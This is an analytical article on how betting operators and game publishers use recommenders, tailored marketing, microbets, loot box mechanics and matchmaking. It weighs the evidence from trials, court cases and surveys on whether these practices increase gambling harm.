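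Dream11 tested the new model for six weeks on four randomly chosen groups of a million players. One group got no recommendations, one saw contests ranked by prize money, and the other two saw rankings from either the new machine-learning model or a rival one. The new model did best on contests joined, entry fees paid and company revenue. The rival model also beat the prize-money ranking on contests joined and entry fees but did poorly on revenue, so getting people to play more does not always earn the company more. The experiment shows that a recommender can increase paid play, but Dream11 did not report any measure of harm, so it is unclear whether the players could afford the extra spending.

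Dream11's model used people's past choices to predict what they would choose. It was not a bandit, and Srilakshmi and colleagues list bandits as future work. But the company routinely tests on players. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) reports that 70 million Dream11 users took part in one experiment.

Bookmakers have published much less. In 2018 a manager at Sportsbet, Australia's largest online bookmaker, described a recommender that matched each customer with the 100 most similar customers, used those customers' bets to predict the customer's next bet, and learned from what the customer did next. It had to work quickly because customers often have only five or ten minutes to bet on a horse race. According to CIO Australia's *Rambo and the machine learning models helping Sportsbet up its games*, the predictions were right about 40% of the time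 in tests, and Sportsbet had not yet started using the tool.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority reports that Sportsbet now feeds live data into recommendation engines that choose what to show on the home page and which odds to display. The regulator does not say that Sportsbet offers customers different odds on the same bet, which would be a separate practice. Databricks, the data company that supplies the system, credits it with greater customer loyalty and revenue in *Creating a personalized gaming experience*, but the figures it gives are for how fast the software processes data.

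Tabcorp, the second-largest online bookmaker in Australia, uses a tool that puts new offers in its app for every customer each day, based on their behaviour, their interests and the time of year. Databricks says the tool helped more customers receive offers they were likely to use, but this doesn't mean the offers changed how much customers bet. Betby, which supplies betting software to other companies, told the BBC that its tools choose content based on a customer's past and current activity, the behaviour of similar customers and trends in sport.

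Tabcorp also texts people when they arrive at a racetrack and encourages them to bet on their phones, according to the marketing firm Merkle. Merkle's parent company, Dentsu, says this approach brought in $50 million in extra turnover. In betting, turnover usually means the amount staked, so if Tabcorp kept 10% of stakes, customers would have lost about $5 million.

Vendors often quote the accuracy of their recommendations, but accuracy reveals little about whether the recommendations change what people bet on. A system that recommends Arsenal to someone who already bets on Arsenal every Saturday would be accurate without changing that person's behaviour. Databricks' *Differentiated and innovative online gaming with data + AI* claims over 75% accuracy for the recommendations at the operator Kaizen Gaming. *Product Recommender Systems in Sports Betting* (Kiss, 2021) describes a recommender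 built for a betting-software vendor with the stated goal of increasing "the player's betting activity". Kiss tested it by replaying ten days of real bets. It predicted them better than a list of the most popular bets did, but a replay can't show whether a recommendation would have led anyone to bet more.

Operators can also predict when someone is about to leave. *Churn prediction in online gambling* (2022) used the daily records of 10,000 players at the operator Gaming1, including their logins, casino plays and sports bets. An operator could use such a forecast to decide when to send a message. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, found one commercial product that offered a single method of sorting customers for two opposite purposes, protecting them and sending them promotions.

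### How automated pricing makes microbets possible

Automated pricing creates the huge number of bets that a recommender can choose from. Before each point in a tennis match, the software takes the latest score from a data feed, estimates each player's chance of winning the point, adds the bookmaker's margin and publishes the odds. It closes betting when the point starts and pays the winners when the point ends.

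If a tennis player has a 64% chance of winning a point on serve, a fair £1 bet on them would return £1.56, including the stake. A bookmaker that pays £1.47 has an edge of about 6%. A person could do this sum for one point, but not for every point of every match on a busy afternoon. In 2018 Sportsbet was updating its prices about 1.7 billion times a year, or roughly seven times for each bet it took. At that bookmaker's edge of about 6%, a customer who bets £5 on each of 150 points can expect to lose about £44, compared with 30p on a single £5 bet.

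In their complaint, Sage and his fellow plaintiff, Terry Thompson, allege that DraftKings offers an average of 517 bets per game and that bets on events within games made up 54% of the money staked in its sportsbook app in 2025. Popular Information reports that Genius Sports, which supplies the data for many of these bets, earned $126.1 million in commissions from live microbetting that year. The company therefore earns more when people bet more during games.

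Sage had bet on sport for 15 years without trouble before he signed up for both apps and began betting on every point of tennis matches. He lost more than $133,000 at FanDuel, almost all of it on bets placed during games. Microbets may have caused his problem, but at about the same time he also gained the ability to bet from his phone, personalised notifications and a VIP host.

### Microbets and problem gambling

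Most research covers in-play betting, which means any bet placed after an event has started. Microbets are the fastest kind. *Clinical Correlates of Sports Betting* summarises the design of a 2016 survey of 1,813 sports bettors by Russell and colleagues. Of those who placed microbets, 78% met the criteria for problem gambling, against 29% of those who did not. Even 29% is about 12 times the rate among all adults in Great Britain, so the sample evidently included many heavy gamblers, and 78% is not a reliable estimate of the rate among microbettors in general.

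Gainsbury, Abarbanel and Blaszczynski (2020), in *The Relationship Between In-Play Betting and Gambling Problems*, surveyed 500 Australians who had bet on sport in the previous four weeks. The 34% who had bet in play had an average PGSI score of 8.76, above the problem-gambling cut-off of 8, compared with 3.68 for the others. They were also younger and gambled more often and in more ways. After adjustment for these and other differences, people who scored 8 or more still had about 2.8 times the odds of having bet in play (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7). For example, if 30% of lower scorers bet in play, about 55% of otherwise similar high scorers would.

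Other kinds of data also show an association between live betting and gambling problems. Gainsbury and colleagues cite an analysis of customers at the European betting site bwin in which live sports betting was the only form of gambling still associated with problems after researchers accounted for 15 others. *Why Do Individuals Engage in In-Play Sports Betting?* cites a survey of 659 Spanish sports bettors in which those with high problem gambling scores were more likely to bet live.

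Surveys taken at one point in time can't show whether fast bets cause people to lose control or attract people who have already lost it. Because Australia bans online in-play betting, many of the in-play bettors in the Australian sample were presumably using unlicensed foreign sites, whose customers may differ in other ways. Adjusting for how often people gamble could also hide part of the effect, if in-play betting harms people by making them gamble more often.

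An operator could settle much of this by hiding microbets from a random group of customers for six weeks and comparing their deposits, losses and PGSI scores with everyone else's. Dream11's tests show that a company can run trials on this scale, and hiding a product exposes nobody to extra risk. Until an operator runs such a trial, the most reasonable view is that microbets probably add to harm, because they speed up play and leave few natural breaks, but by much less than the gap between 78% and 29% suggests.

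### Restricting customers who win

Bookmakers cut the maximum stake they accept from some skilled bettors, a practice CBS News described as capping winners. They can do this before a customer has won much. Someone who regularly bets at odds of 3.0 shortly before the market moves to 2.5 probably has information missing from the bookmaker's model, even if their first few bets lose.

Restricting skilled customers can raise revenue considerably. Suppose 95 customers lose £100 each and five skilled ones win £400 each. The bookmaker makes £7,500. If it limits the five to trivial stakes, it makes about £9,500. Popular Information cites the journalist Danny Funt's finding that sportsbooks also remove winning players from VIP schemes.

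Bookmakers have a reasonable case for some limits. Automated prices contain mistakes, and a spectator at the court may see who won a point before the data feed reports it. Without limits, a few well-informed people could exploit these errors and delays until the bookmaker offered everyone worse odds or fewer bets.

But the practice also means that a bookmaker can judge individual customers by their betting records and cap their stakes without being asked. It could also cap the stakes of someone who has made eight deposits since midnight, though that would reduce its revenue.

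## What tailored marketing does to people with gambling problems

Operators can rank customers by how they respond to a bonus and choose when to message them, but this doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. Critics of tailored marketing make three claims: that people with gambling problems receive more of it than other customers, that it makes them gamble more, and that algorithmic tailoring does more harm than untailored marketing. A British court case gives unusually detailed evidence of how one company treated one problem gambler. An Australian randomised trial supports the claim that direct marketing increases gambling. There is very little evidence on how much harm algorithmic tailoring adds.

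### The Sky Betting case

A man anonymised in court as RTM activated an account with the British operator Sky Betting & Gaming in April 2017. He had a serious gambling problem, which he overcame by early 2019. He then asked the company for its data on him and sued. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that he had lost £46,000 and that the data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

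Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer's behaviour. The company also received data from other firms, including 19,000 data points from Iovation. Its marketing team used propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something such as take up an offer. Customers' responses to each campaign informed the next one.

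RTM received no direct marketing for his first three months. It began on 28 July 2017, two days after the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences. In 2017 and 2018 the company sent him at least 1,389 emails, or about two a day, offering free bets and special prizes and encouraging him to spend. The Guardian reports that he often deposited money as a direct result. The company labelled him a "high-value" customer and wanted to "win back" his custom when he stopped playing.

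A separate system was supposed to block marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never did so for RTM, even when he was gambling all his wages. The High Court found that its financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach. If a trigger were a loss of £5,000 in a month, for example, someone living on £2,000 a month could not reach it without savings or borrowing. RTM still spent enough for the marketing team to value him as a customer. The company eventually suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

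### What the courts decided about consent

The company said RTM had consented to the marketing. Under data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the company's records, in April 2018 RTM ticked boxes to say that he had read and accepted new terms and a privacy notice, then chose to keep his existing marketing preferences. He had no memory of doing so. He said he hadn't read the notice and would have ticked the boxes only to make it go away.

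In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled in RTM's favour. She accepted that the 2018 process gave most customers a proper choice, but held that RTM's consent was not free enough because his clicks came from the same craving that drove him to gamble. She said it might be "a fine balance". She confined the decision to the facts of the case and left compensation for later, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2025) notes that RTM might still not recover substantial losses, because the court had yet to consider what caused them.

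The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) held that the test of consent is objective. A court should look at what the customer did, what the company told them, and the general relationship between the company and its customers, not at what was in the particular customer's mind. He reasoned that under Collins Rice's approach, no company could be sure it had consent, because any customer might have an addiction that the company couldn't detect. He said companies selling alcohol would face the same risk, as would any company whose customer ticked a box at gunpoint. The court also found the High Court's decision procedurally unfair, because RTM had never argued that his addiction invalidated his consent and the company had too little chance to respond to the idea.

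The company and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, both suggested a compromise in which addiction would count against consent if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this too, partly because courts would have to investigate the state of mind of both the customer and the company. He suggested instead that using someone's data might be unfair, and so unlawful, if the company knew or should have known that something had overridden that person's will. RTM had not argued his case that way, but his other complaints of unfairness remain undecided.

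If courts adopt that suggestion, an operator's software could become evidence against it, because an operator whose model had flagged a customer as probably addicted would find it hard to deny that it knew. The words "should have known" matter because without them an operator could protect itself by never building such a model.

The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, but RTM appealed. He wants the Supreme Court to decide, among other issues, whether consent has a subjective element. The Supreme Court granted him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026 (UK Supreme Court, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026).

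The Court of Appeal's ruling leaves most of the evidence about the profiling intact. Its main correction concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and there was no evidence that it used cookies to tailor the emails RTM complained about. Stricter rules on cookies would therefore do little to stop this kind of marketing. No court has yet decided whether the emails made RTM gamble more.

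### Whether vulnerable players receive more marketing

RTM's case shows that a profiling system can treat a problem gambler as an especially attractive customer. It can't show how often this happens, because he sued over what had happened to him. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be among those most at risk. One would also expect this overlap from a model like the one at DraftKings, which ranked customers by how profitably they responded to bonuses.

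Tailored marketing can affect vulnerable people even when no one targets them on purpose. The Information Commissioner's Office reprimanded Sky Betting & Gaming in September 2024 for sharing customers' data with advertising companies without consent, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

Will Prochaska, who leads the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told the Guardian that the company's practices were "indicative of how the sector operates". He may be right, but the court evidence covers only one company between 2017 and early 2019. Its owner, Flutter, says it has since made "significant changes". Other companies have also failed to exclude people they should have protected. In 2023 the Gambling Commission fined Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to people who had self-excluded, whom it could identify without a model.

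People with gambling problems therefore probably receive more tailored marketing than other customers, but the size of the gap is unknown. They tend to gamble more often, so they would probably receive more messages even from a company that simply emailed its most active customers. An operator could measure the gap by giving the PGSI to a random sample of customers and counting the offers each had received. A fair comparison would also match people who bet similar amounts, to see whether the model sends more offers to people with gambling problems or just to anyone who bets heavily.

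### A trial of opting out

The best evidence that direct marketing increases gambling comes from a randomised trial in Australia in July and August 2023. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, recruited 227 people who regularly bet on sport or racing. All of them agreed in principle to opt out of direct marketing (emails, texts and app notifications). The researchers grouped them by Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) band, age and gender, then randomly assigned 96 to opt out with every bookmaker they used and provide proof. The other 131 kept receiving messages.

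For two weeks, participants answered a short survey every 48 hours about their bets, spending and gambling harms since the previous survey. Such frequent surveys rely less on memory than a questionnaire about the past year. The last column of the table reverses the published comparison to show how much higher each figure was for people who kept receiving messages.

| Outcome | Opt-out group compared with controls | Controls compared with opt-out group |
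|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 23% fewer | 30% more |
| Money spent | 39% less | 64% more |
| Short-term harms | 67% fewer | 3 times as many |

Spending fell by a larger percentage than the number of bets did, which suggests the average bet was about a fifth smaller. These figures are differences between group averages, but the NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* misreports them as shares of people, as if 67% of those who opted out had reported fewer harms.

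The trial assigned people to groups at random, so heavy gamblers were as likely as anyone else to be in either group. This makes it possible to separate cause from effect, which an ordinary survey cannot do. Gambling Research Australia's *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (2024) describes the trial as the first real-world experiment to support a causal link from direct marketing to betting, spending and harm.

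The size of the effect is much less certain. On the statistical model's scale, the 95% confidence intervals include effects only a quarter to two-fifths as large as the main estimates. Participants also reported their own betting and knew which group they were in. Someone who has just unsubscribed from bookmakers' messages may feel they should bet less, or may report betting less than they do. Bookmakers could remove much of this problem by stopping messages to a random group of customers without telling them, and measuring their betting from account records.

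The uneven group sizes, 96 and 131, are another concern, though they would be harmless if the researchers planned them. If the researchers intended to split the 227 people equally, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that people who failed to provide proof dropped out of the opt-out group, which might have left people who were more organised, or keener to cut down, than the controls.

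Two weeks is also a short time. Some people may have only postponed their bets, while others might have benefited more given more time, as the habit of responding to messages wore off. Because everyone in the trial was willing to opt out, the results may not apply to people who would refuse to give up their free bets.

About 52% of participants scored 3 or more on the PGSI, so they were at moderate risk or had a gambling problem. The headline results are averages across these participants and those at lower risk. They show that direct marketing affects a group containing many vulnerable people, but they don't measure how much it affects problem gamblers in particular.

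According to the NSW Government, the wider research project found the greatest risk in messages offering bonus bets and matched deposits, in which the bookmaker adds credit when a customer deposits money. This is plausible, since a matched deposit gives people a reason to deposit more. But the trial can't confirm that these messages are riskier than others, because opting out stopped every kind of message at once.

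In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, Rockloff said that the trial strengthens the case for tighter regulation and potentially a complete ban. It does, but a ban might have a smaller effect than opting out did. People who unsubscribe make a decision about their own gambling, and that decision might help them cut down even if the messages had little effect. A ban wouldn't involve that decision, but it would reach people who would never get round to unsubscribing.

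Overall, the trial is fairly good evidence that direct marketing increases betting, but the exact percentages deserve much less confidence.

### Whether they would gamble anyway

People in the trial who opted out still placed 77% as many bets as the controls and spent 61% as much. If vulnerable participants responded roughly like the others, this suggests that people with gambling problems would do most of their gambling with or without marketing, which is one defence of the industry. But the other 39% of spending is a lot of money, and it may do a disproportionate amount of harm.

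Suppose someone can afford to lose £250 a month but loses £500. They are £250 short for rent and bills. If their losses fall by 39%, to £305, the shortfall drops to £55, a reduction of 78%. This could help explain why reported harms in the trial fell by more than spending did. Someone with debts of £50,000 might get much less relief from the same cut in losses.

Operators could also argue that if they stopped sending messages, their customers would just move to a rival. The trial is a reasonable test of this, because participants opted out of messages from all their bookmakers and reported their total betting. The benefit could be smaller if one bookmaker stopped sending offers while its competitors continued, which is an argument for a rule covering every bookmaker.

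An irrelevant offer is the easiest kind for a person trying to stop gambling to ignore. This weakens another defence of tailoring, that it spares people irrelevant advertising. Someone who bets only on football presumably doesn't want emails about bingo, and might prefer one useful offer to ten useless ones. But RTM's experience suggests that tailoring doesn't necessarily mean fewer messages, since he received about two emails a day.

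Wanting an offer is also poor evidence of benefiting from it. Collins Rice accepted that RTM wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it". An operator that judged relevance by how often he opened the emails or used the free bets would have concluded that the marketing was serving him well.

### Whether the algorithm adds harm

The trial compared people who received messages with people who did not. Presumably only some of the messages were tailored, so the results can't show whether tailoring made the messages more harmful.

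Researchers could survey gamblers about how many personalised offers they receive and whether they bet more as a result. The answers could show how common such offers seem to be, how people feel about them, and whether those with high scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) report more of them. They would be much weaker evidence that personalisation causes harm, because companies send more offers to people who already gamble heavily, and people with gambling problems may remember the offers better.

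Customers also can't see how an operator chose an offer. Collins Rice found that RTM was "genuinely astounded" to discover the scale of the profiling, and even that it existed. If a survey of perceived personalisation had asked him in 2018 whether software was tailoring his emails, he might well have said no and been counted as having experienced none.

An algorithm can increase harm just by changing who receives an offer, even if the offer itself stays the same. Imagine 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are vulnerable. The operator has 1,300 identical free bets to give away, and each one causes a harmful loss for 10% of the vulnerable people who receive it and 1% of the others. Suppose the algorithm makes vulnerable customers four times as likely as others to get one:

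| How the operator chooses | Vulnerable recipients | Other recipients | Harmful losses caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 130 | 1,170 | about 25 |
| With the algorithm | 400 | 900 | 49 |

The algorithm roughly doubles the harm without making any offer more persuasive. If it instead favoured affluent customers and chose only 50 vulnerable people, the same free bets would cause less harm, with about 18 harmful losses. Which outcome is closer to reality depends on what the model has learned and whom the operator excludes.

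An operator could test the effect of algorithmic targeting by dividing customers at random into three groups. The first group would get no offers. In the second, the operator would send offers to customers picked at random. In the third, the algorithm would pick the recipients, with the offers and the number sent kept the same. Researchers would then record everyone's losses, self-exclusions and scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) for several months. They would need to compare whole groups, including members who weren't picked for an offer, because the people the algorithm picked would differ from those picked at random.

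An operator could measure the effect of marketing by comparing people who get no offers with people who get random offers, and the added effect of targeting by comparing random offers with those the algorithm chooses. To test tailored wording or timing as well, it could randomly send some recipients a standard message and others a personalised one.

Such a trial would have to be far larger than the Australian one. If another 1% of customers in the example above suffered a harmful loss for reasons unrelated to the offers, researchers would need about 36,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the algorithm's effect. A large operator could easily run a trial of this size, as Dream11's tests show.

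The ethical problem is harder, because the trial would deliberately send free bets to some people who can't control their gambling. Excluding everyone with signs of harm would make the trial safer but would also remove many of the people it was meant to study. Researchers could avoid much of this problem if operators that already send or withhold some offers at random shared their old records. Researchers could then check which customers later self-excluded, instead of sending out more free bets.

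## Loot boxes: odds, tailored offers and evidence of harm

Video game publishers, many of whose customers are children, can record their customers' behaviour in as much detail as betting companies do. Loot boxes are the part of the publishers' business that most resembles gambling, although most buyers hope to win a virtual item rather than money.

*Better than industry self-regulation*, a 2025 study of mobile games in South Korea, cites an estimate by the European age-rating body PEGI that 2–3% of console and PC games contain loot boxes. It also cites independent researchers who found them in 36% of the most-played games on Steam, a large online store for PC games. Both figures could be right, because thousands of little-played games have no loot boxes while some of the most popular ones do, including Electronic Arts' EA FC football series.

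### What a player pays for

A loot box may look like a chest, a crate or a pack of cards, and a short animation plays before the item appears. Publishers sort the items into rarity tiers with names such as "common" and "legendary", and players are least likely to get an item from the top tier. An item may make a player stronger or only change how a character looks.

Many games sell boxes for a virtual currency that players buy with real money, which makes the price harder to follow. If a box costs 300 gems and gems come in packs of 1,000 for £10, a player who buys one pack can open three boxes and will have 100 gems left. Those gems are worth £1 but won't open another box unless the player buys a second pack.

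Duplicates also raise the cost of completing a set. If a set has ten equally likely items, completing it takes 29 boxes on average, rather than the ten it would take without duplicates. The last missing item alone takes an average of ten boxes.

Some games let players sell what they win. On Steam, players can sell certain items to one another for store credit, and unofficial websites pay cash. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) sampled young Canadian gamers who were unusually keen and recruited mostly through Reddit. In that sample, 63% of those who did not gamble and 85% of those who did had sold an item from a loot box. *Loot box engagement*, a 2022 review, lists an earlier study in which 28% of one sample and 40% of another had done so.

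If players can resell the items they win, we can calculate something like a house edge. Suppose a £2.50 box has a 0.6% chance of containing an item that sells for £300, and otherwise contains one that sells for 20p. The average resale value is about £2, so the buyer loses 50p a box on average, or 20% of the price. Resale also matters legally, because regulators often treat the chance to cash out as part of what makes something gambling, as *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) points out.

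### The cost of a rare item

Suppose a player wants one particular item, which appears in 0.6% of boxes at £2.50 each. The average cost of getting it is the price divided by the chance:

£2.50 ÷ 0.006 ≈ £417

That is the cost of about 167 boxes. It would be easy to conclude that anyone who opens 167 boxes will get the item, but each box is a separate draw with a 99.4% chance of failure. The share of buyers who still lack the item after n boxes is 0.994 multiplied by itself n times:

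| Boxes opened | Money spent | Buyers who still lack the item |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £125 | 74% |
| 116 | £290 | 50% |
| 167 | £417.50 | 37% |
| 383 | £957.50 | 10% |
| 766 | £1,915 | 1% |

Half of the buyers who keep going until they succeed pay £290 or less. The unluckiest tenth pay more than £950, which pulls up the average. Earlier purchases don't change the odds, so someone who has already spent £417 without success should still expect to spend another £417 on average.

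### How a guarantee changes the calculation

Many games guarantee the item after a certain number of failures, a feature that players call a "pity" system. If the guarantee applies at the 90th box, nobody pays more than £225. The average number of boxes is:

(1 − 0.994⁹⁰) ÷ 0.006 ≈ 70

The average cost therefore falls from £417 to about £174. This benefits anyone who would otherwise have kept buying and protects the unluckiest players most.

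But a guarantee also gives players a reason to continue. A player who has failed 80 times will get the item within ten more boxes, for £25 or less, so they are right to feel that a win is due, as they would not be on an ordinary slot game. About 62% of players who spend £200 on 80 boxes are in this position. If the counter resets when a promotion ends, players who stop lose their progress.

A guarantee doesn't necessarily make the item cheaper either, because the publisher can lower the ordinary odds at the same time. With a 0.19% chance per box and a guarantee at the 200th, the average cost is about £416, almost exactly what it was without a guarantee. About two-thirds of buyers would have to buy all 200 boxes, at a total of £500.

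Some games guarantee an item from the top tier, but not necessarily the one the player wants. Suppose the first top-tier item has a 50% chance of being the right one and, if it isn't, the second is certain to be. With the original 0.6% odds and a guarantee at every 90th box, the average cost rises from £174 to £261 and the maximum from £225 to £450. A player who knows the 0.6% figure but not these rules can't work out what the item will cost.

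### What publishers can tailor

A publisher can personalise almost everything around a loot box without changing its odds. Software can set an offer's price, timing and contents. A player who has just lost a match might see a discounted pack containing the weapon their opponent used. In a puzzle game, the software could make a level slightly too hard, then sell five extra moves to a player who has nearly finished it.

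Changing the price has much the same effect as changing the odds. If two players have the same 0.6% chance of getting an item, but one pays £2.50 a box and the other pays £1.25, the item costs them an average of £417 and £208 respectively. Published odds therefore don't show whether players get equally good deals. The player who gets the discount isn't necessarily better off, because a publisher has most reason to offer it to someone who will then buy many more boxes.

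Patents give some idea of what publishers have considered. *Unfair play?* (King, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2019) analysed 13 patents for in-game purchasing systems, including one from Activision for personalised messages to players. Their search also found a patent for a system that adjusts what users pay for virtual items. King and colleagues warn that companies often leave their methods unpatented to keep them secret, so patents are a poor guide to common practice. A company can also patent something it never uses.

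Direct accounts of tailored offers are rare. King and colleagues cite an anonymous producer of free-to-play games who said in 2015 that his company searched its data for highly active players and made items to sell to them. He said the company looked at their social media pages to learn what they liked, and might offer an item in the colours of a player's favourite sports team. This is the same kind of attention a VIP host gives a gambler, except that the player has no reason to suspect it.

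Researchers have also tested tailored offers and prices. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for game companies, cites a large field experiment on prices in a free-to-play game, a study of personalised content and spending in a mobile puzzle game, and an article on using bandit algorithms to choose among marketing options. These are good evidence that parts of the industry experiment with what players see and pay. They don't establish that players with gambling problems get different offers. That would require comparing vulnerable customers with others, and betting companies have not published such a comparison either.

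### Matchmaking that encourages spending

Multiplayer games use matchmaking software to choose opponents and teammates, usually players of similar skill with good connections to each other. In 2015 Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, applied for a patent on a matchmaking system also designed to encourage purchases.

The abstract of Activision's matchmaking patent, quoted in PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy*, describes matching a "junior player" with an expert who uses items the junior player might want to buy. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Activision patent matchmaking system pushing microtransactions* reports that after the purchase, the system could place the buyer in matches where the new weapon works especially well, so that the money seems well spent.

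In October 2017, the US patent office granted Activision a patent on matchmaking that encourages players to buy microtransactions. After the patent made the news, Activision quickly said that a research team working independently of its game studios had filed it and that it "has not been implemented in-game", according to Gwaltney (2017) in *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*. Kotaku Australia's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions* reported that the studio Bungie also said none of the system's functions appeared in its game Destiny. The patent is evidence that Activision thought of the idea, but not that it used it, and the 2017 denials can't rule out later use.

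Electronic Arts, another large publisher, worked on a related idea. In *EOMM* (2017), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, proposed matchmaking that keeps as many people as possible playing. They used data from one of the company's games to estimate the chance that a player would stop for at least a week after a given run of results. The chance was 5.1% after three losses in a row, but about 2.7% after two losses followed by a win.

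Suppose a player who has lost twice meets one who has won twice. Leaving out draws, the figures from Chen and colleagues give:

| Result for the player who has lost twice | Chance that this player stops | Chance that the opponent stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Loses | 5.1% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

An even match has an average total of 8.2%. If the player on the losing run has an 80% chance of winning, the total falls to about 7.8%, so the system would tend to give this player a weaker opponent. It calculates this total for every possible pair of waiting players, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest overall total.

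Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches, this time counting players who stopped for at least eight hours. With 500 players waiting, it kept an average of 261 playing after each round, compared with 259 under ordinary skill-based matchmaking. Across the four larger group sizes, the average improvement was about 0.7%. In the smallest group, of 100 players, the method did slightly worse than skill-based matchmaking.

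The simulation used the same model to choose the matches and to determine who stopped playing. Its results therefore depend on the model being right about how people react, which is the main thing a test on real players would have to check. Chen and colleagues reported no such test or any use in a released game. They noted that a company could replace the goal of keeping people playing with another, such as increasing spending.

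Even if the method works, its link to gambling harm is indirect. A player who gets an easy win after two losses may simply enjoy the evening more. The risk is greater in a game that offers loot boxes between matches, because each extra match is another chance to sell one.

### Whether some players get worse odds

A publisher could also vary the odds, for example by giving a new player a lucky first box or a heavy spender worse odds. It is unknown whether any released game adjusts the odds according to a player's spending. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) points to industry patents for altering loot box probabilities, but says that this kind of personalisation is difficult to verify. A guarantee makes the odds depend on a player's past failures, but it is not personalisation of this kind if the same rule applies to everyone.

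If a publisher secretly halved some players' chance of getting the item, from 0.6% to 0.3%, those players would be very unlikely to notice. After 167 boxes, 61% of them would still lack it, compared with 37% of other players, so bad luck could easily explain any one person's results.

Researchers would need to open about 7,800 boxes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At £2.50 a box, the boxes for both groups would cost £39,000, and researchers would also need to know which group each account belonged to. A regulator with the power to inspect the publisher's software could check for the difference far more cheaply.

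### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of problem gambling. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and measured the link with eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates roughly how much of the variation in spending is associated with differences in problem gambling. Eta squared was 0.054 for loot boxes and 0.004 for other in-game purchases.

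If people with gambling problems simply spent more on everything in a game, the link should have been similar for fixed-price items. The difference between the two figures suggests that the element of chance matters.

The participants had chosen to join a study about loot boxes, which could have skewed the result. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know the study's topic. They found a link of almost the same strength (0.051), so this kind of self-selection is unlikely to explain it.

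The paper on the first survey wrongly reported a much larger figure, that whether someone was a problem gambler accounted for 37.7% of the variation in loot box spending. Zendle and Cairns (2019) withdrew the claim in *Correction*. They had carried it over from an earlier draft that used a different test.

Palmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled several studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of the people in the top half for loot box spending would also be in the top half for gambling symptoms, compared with 50% if there were no link. The association is consistent but too weak to identify a problem gambler from their loot box spending.

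There is less agreement about wellbeing in general. In *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two survey datasets to compare distress with the share of disposable income people spent on loot boxes. In one dataset, people who spent a larger share were more distressed, and problem gambling symptoms accounted for some or all of the association. The two datasets gave different results, so the link with distress is much less certain than the link with problem gambling.

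### Three explanations

Loot boxes might lead people to gamble, which researchers call the gateway hypothesis. Alternatively, people who already have a gambling problem might buy more loot boxes, or a shared trait such as impulsivity might lead to both. More than one of these can be true, and *Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* also raises the possibility that gambling and buying loot boxes reinforce each other. As with microbets, surveys taken at a single point in time can't show which of these explanations are right.

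There is good reason to think that gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. In Palmer and colleagues' sample, the median gambler had spent $240 on them in the past year, compared with $15 for people who did not gamble. *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?* (Hall, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study which found that players with gambling problems in particular spent less after the game Heroes of the Storm removed its paid loot boxes. This fits the idea that the boxes themselves attracted their money, and makes it less likely that they would have spent as much on anything the game sold. But there was no comparison with a similar game that kept its loot boxes, so some of the fall could have other causes. For example, people who are spending unusually heavily when a study begins often spend less later anyway.

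To test the gateway hypothesis, researchers need to follow people who don't yet gamble. Palmer and colleagues surveyed gamers aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia in July 2021 and again six months later. Of the 83 who said they did not currently gamble, 54 completed the second survey, and seven of those 54 had started gambling.

Among those 54, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, after adjustment for spending on fixed-price items. Only seven people started gambling, so a result of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.118, against the researchers' preset threshold of 0.0125). A Bayesian analysis, which combined the new data with earlier evidence, gave a similar estimate of 27% and moderate support for a real link. But the earlier evidence came from a larger study by two of the same three researchers, so the confirmation is not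 fully independent. The new data agree with the earlier study but are weak evidence on their own.

The results on spending were clearer. People who had spent more on loot boxes in the year before the first survey went on to spend more on gambling (p = 0.005), while spending on fixed-price items made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for loot box spending. This is evidence against the idea that the link exists only because some people spend more on everything.

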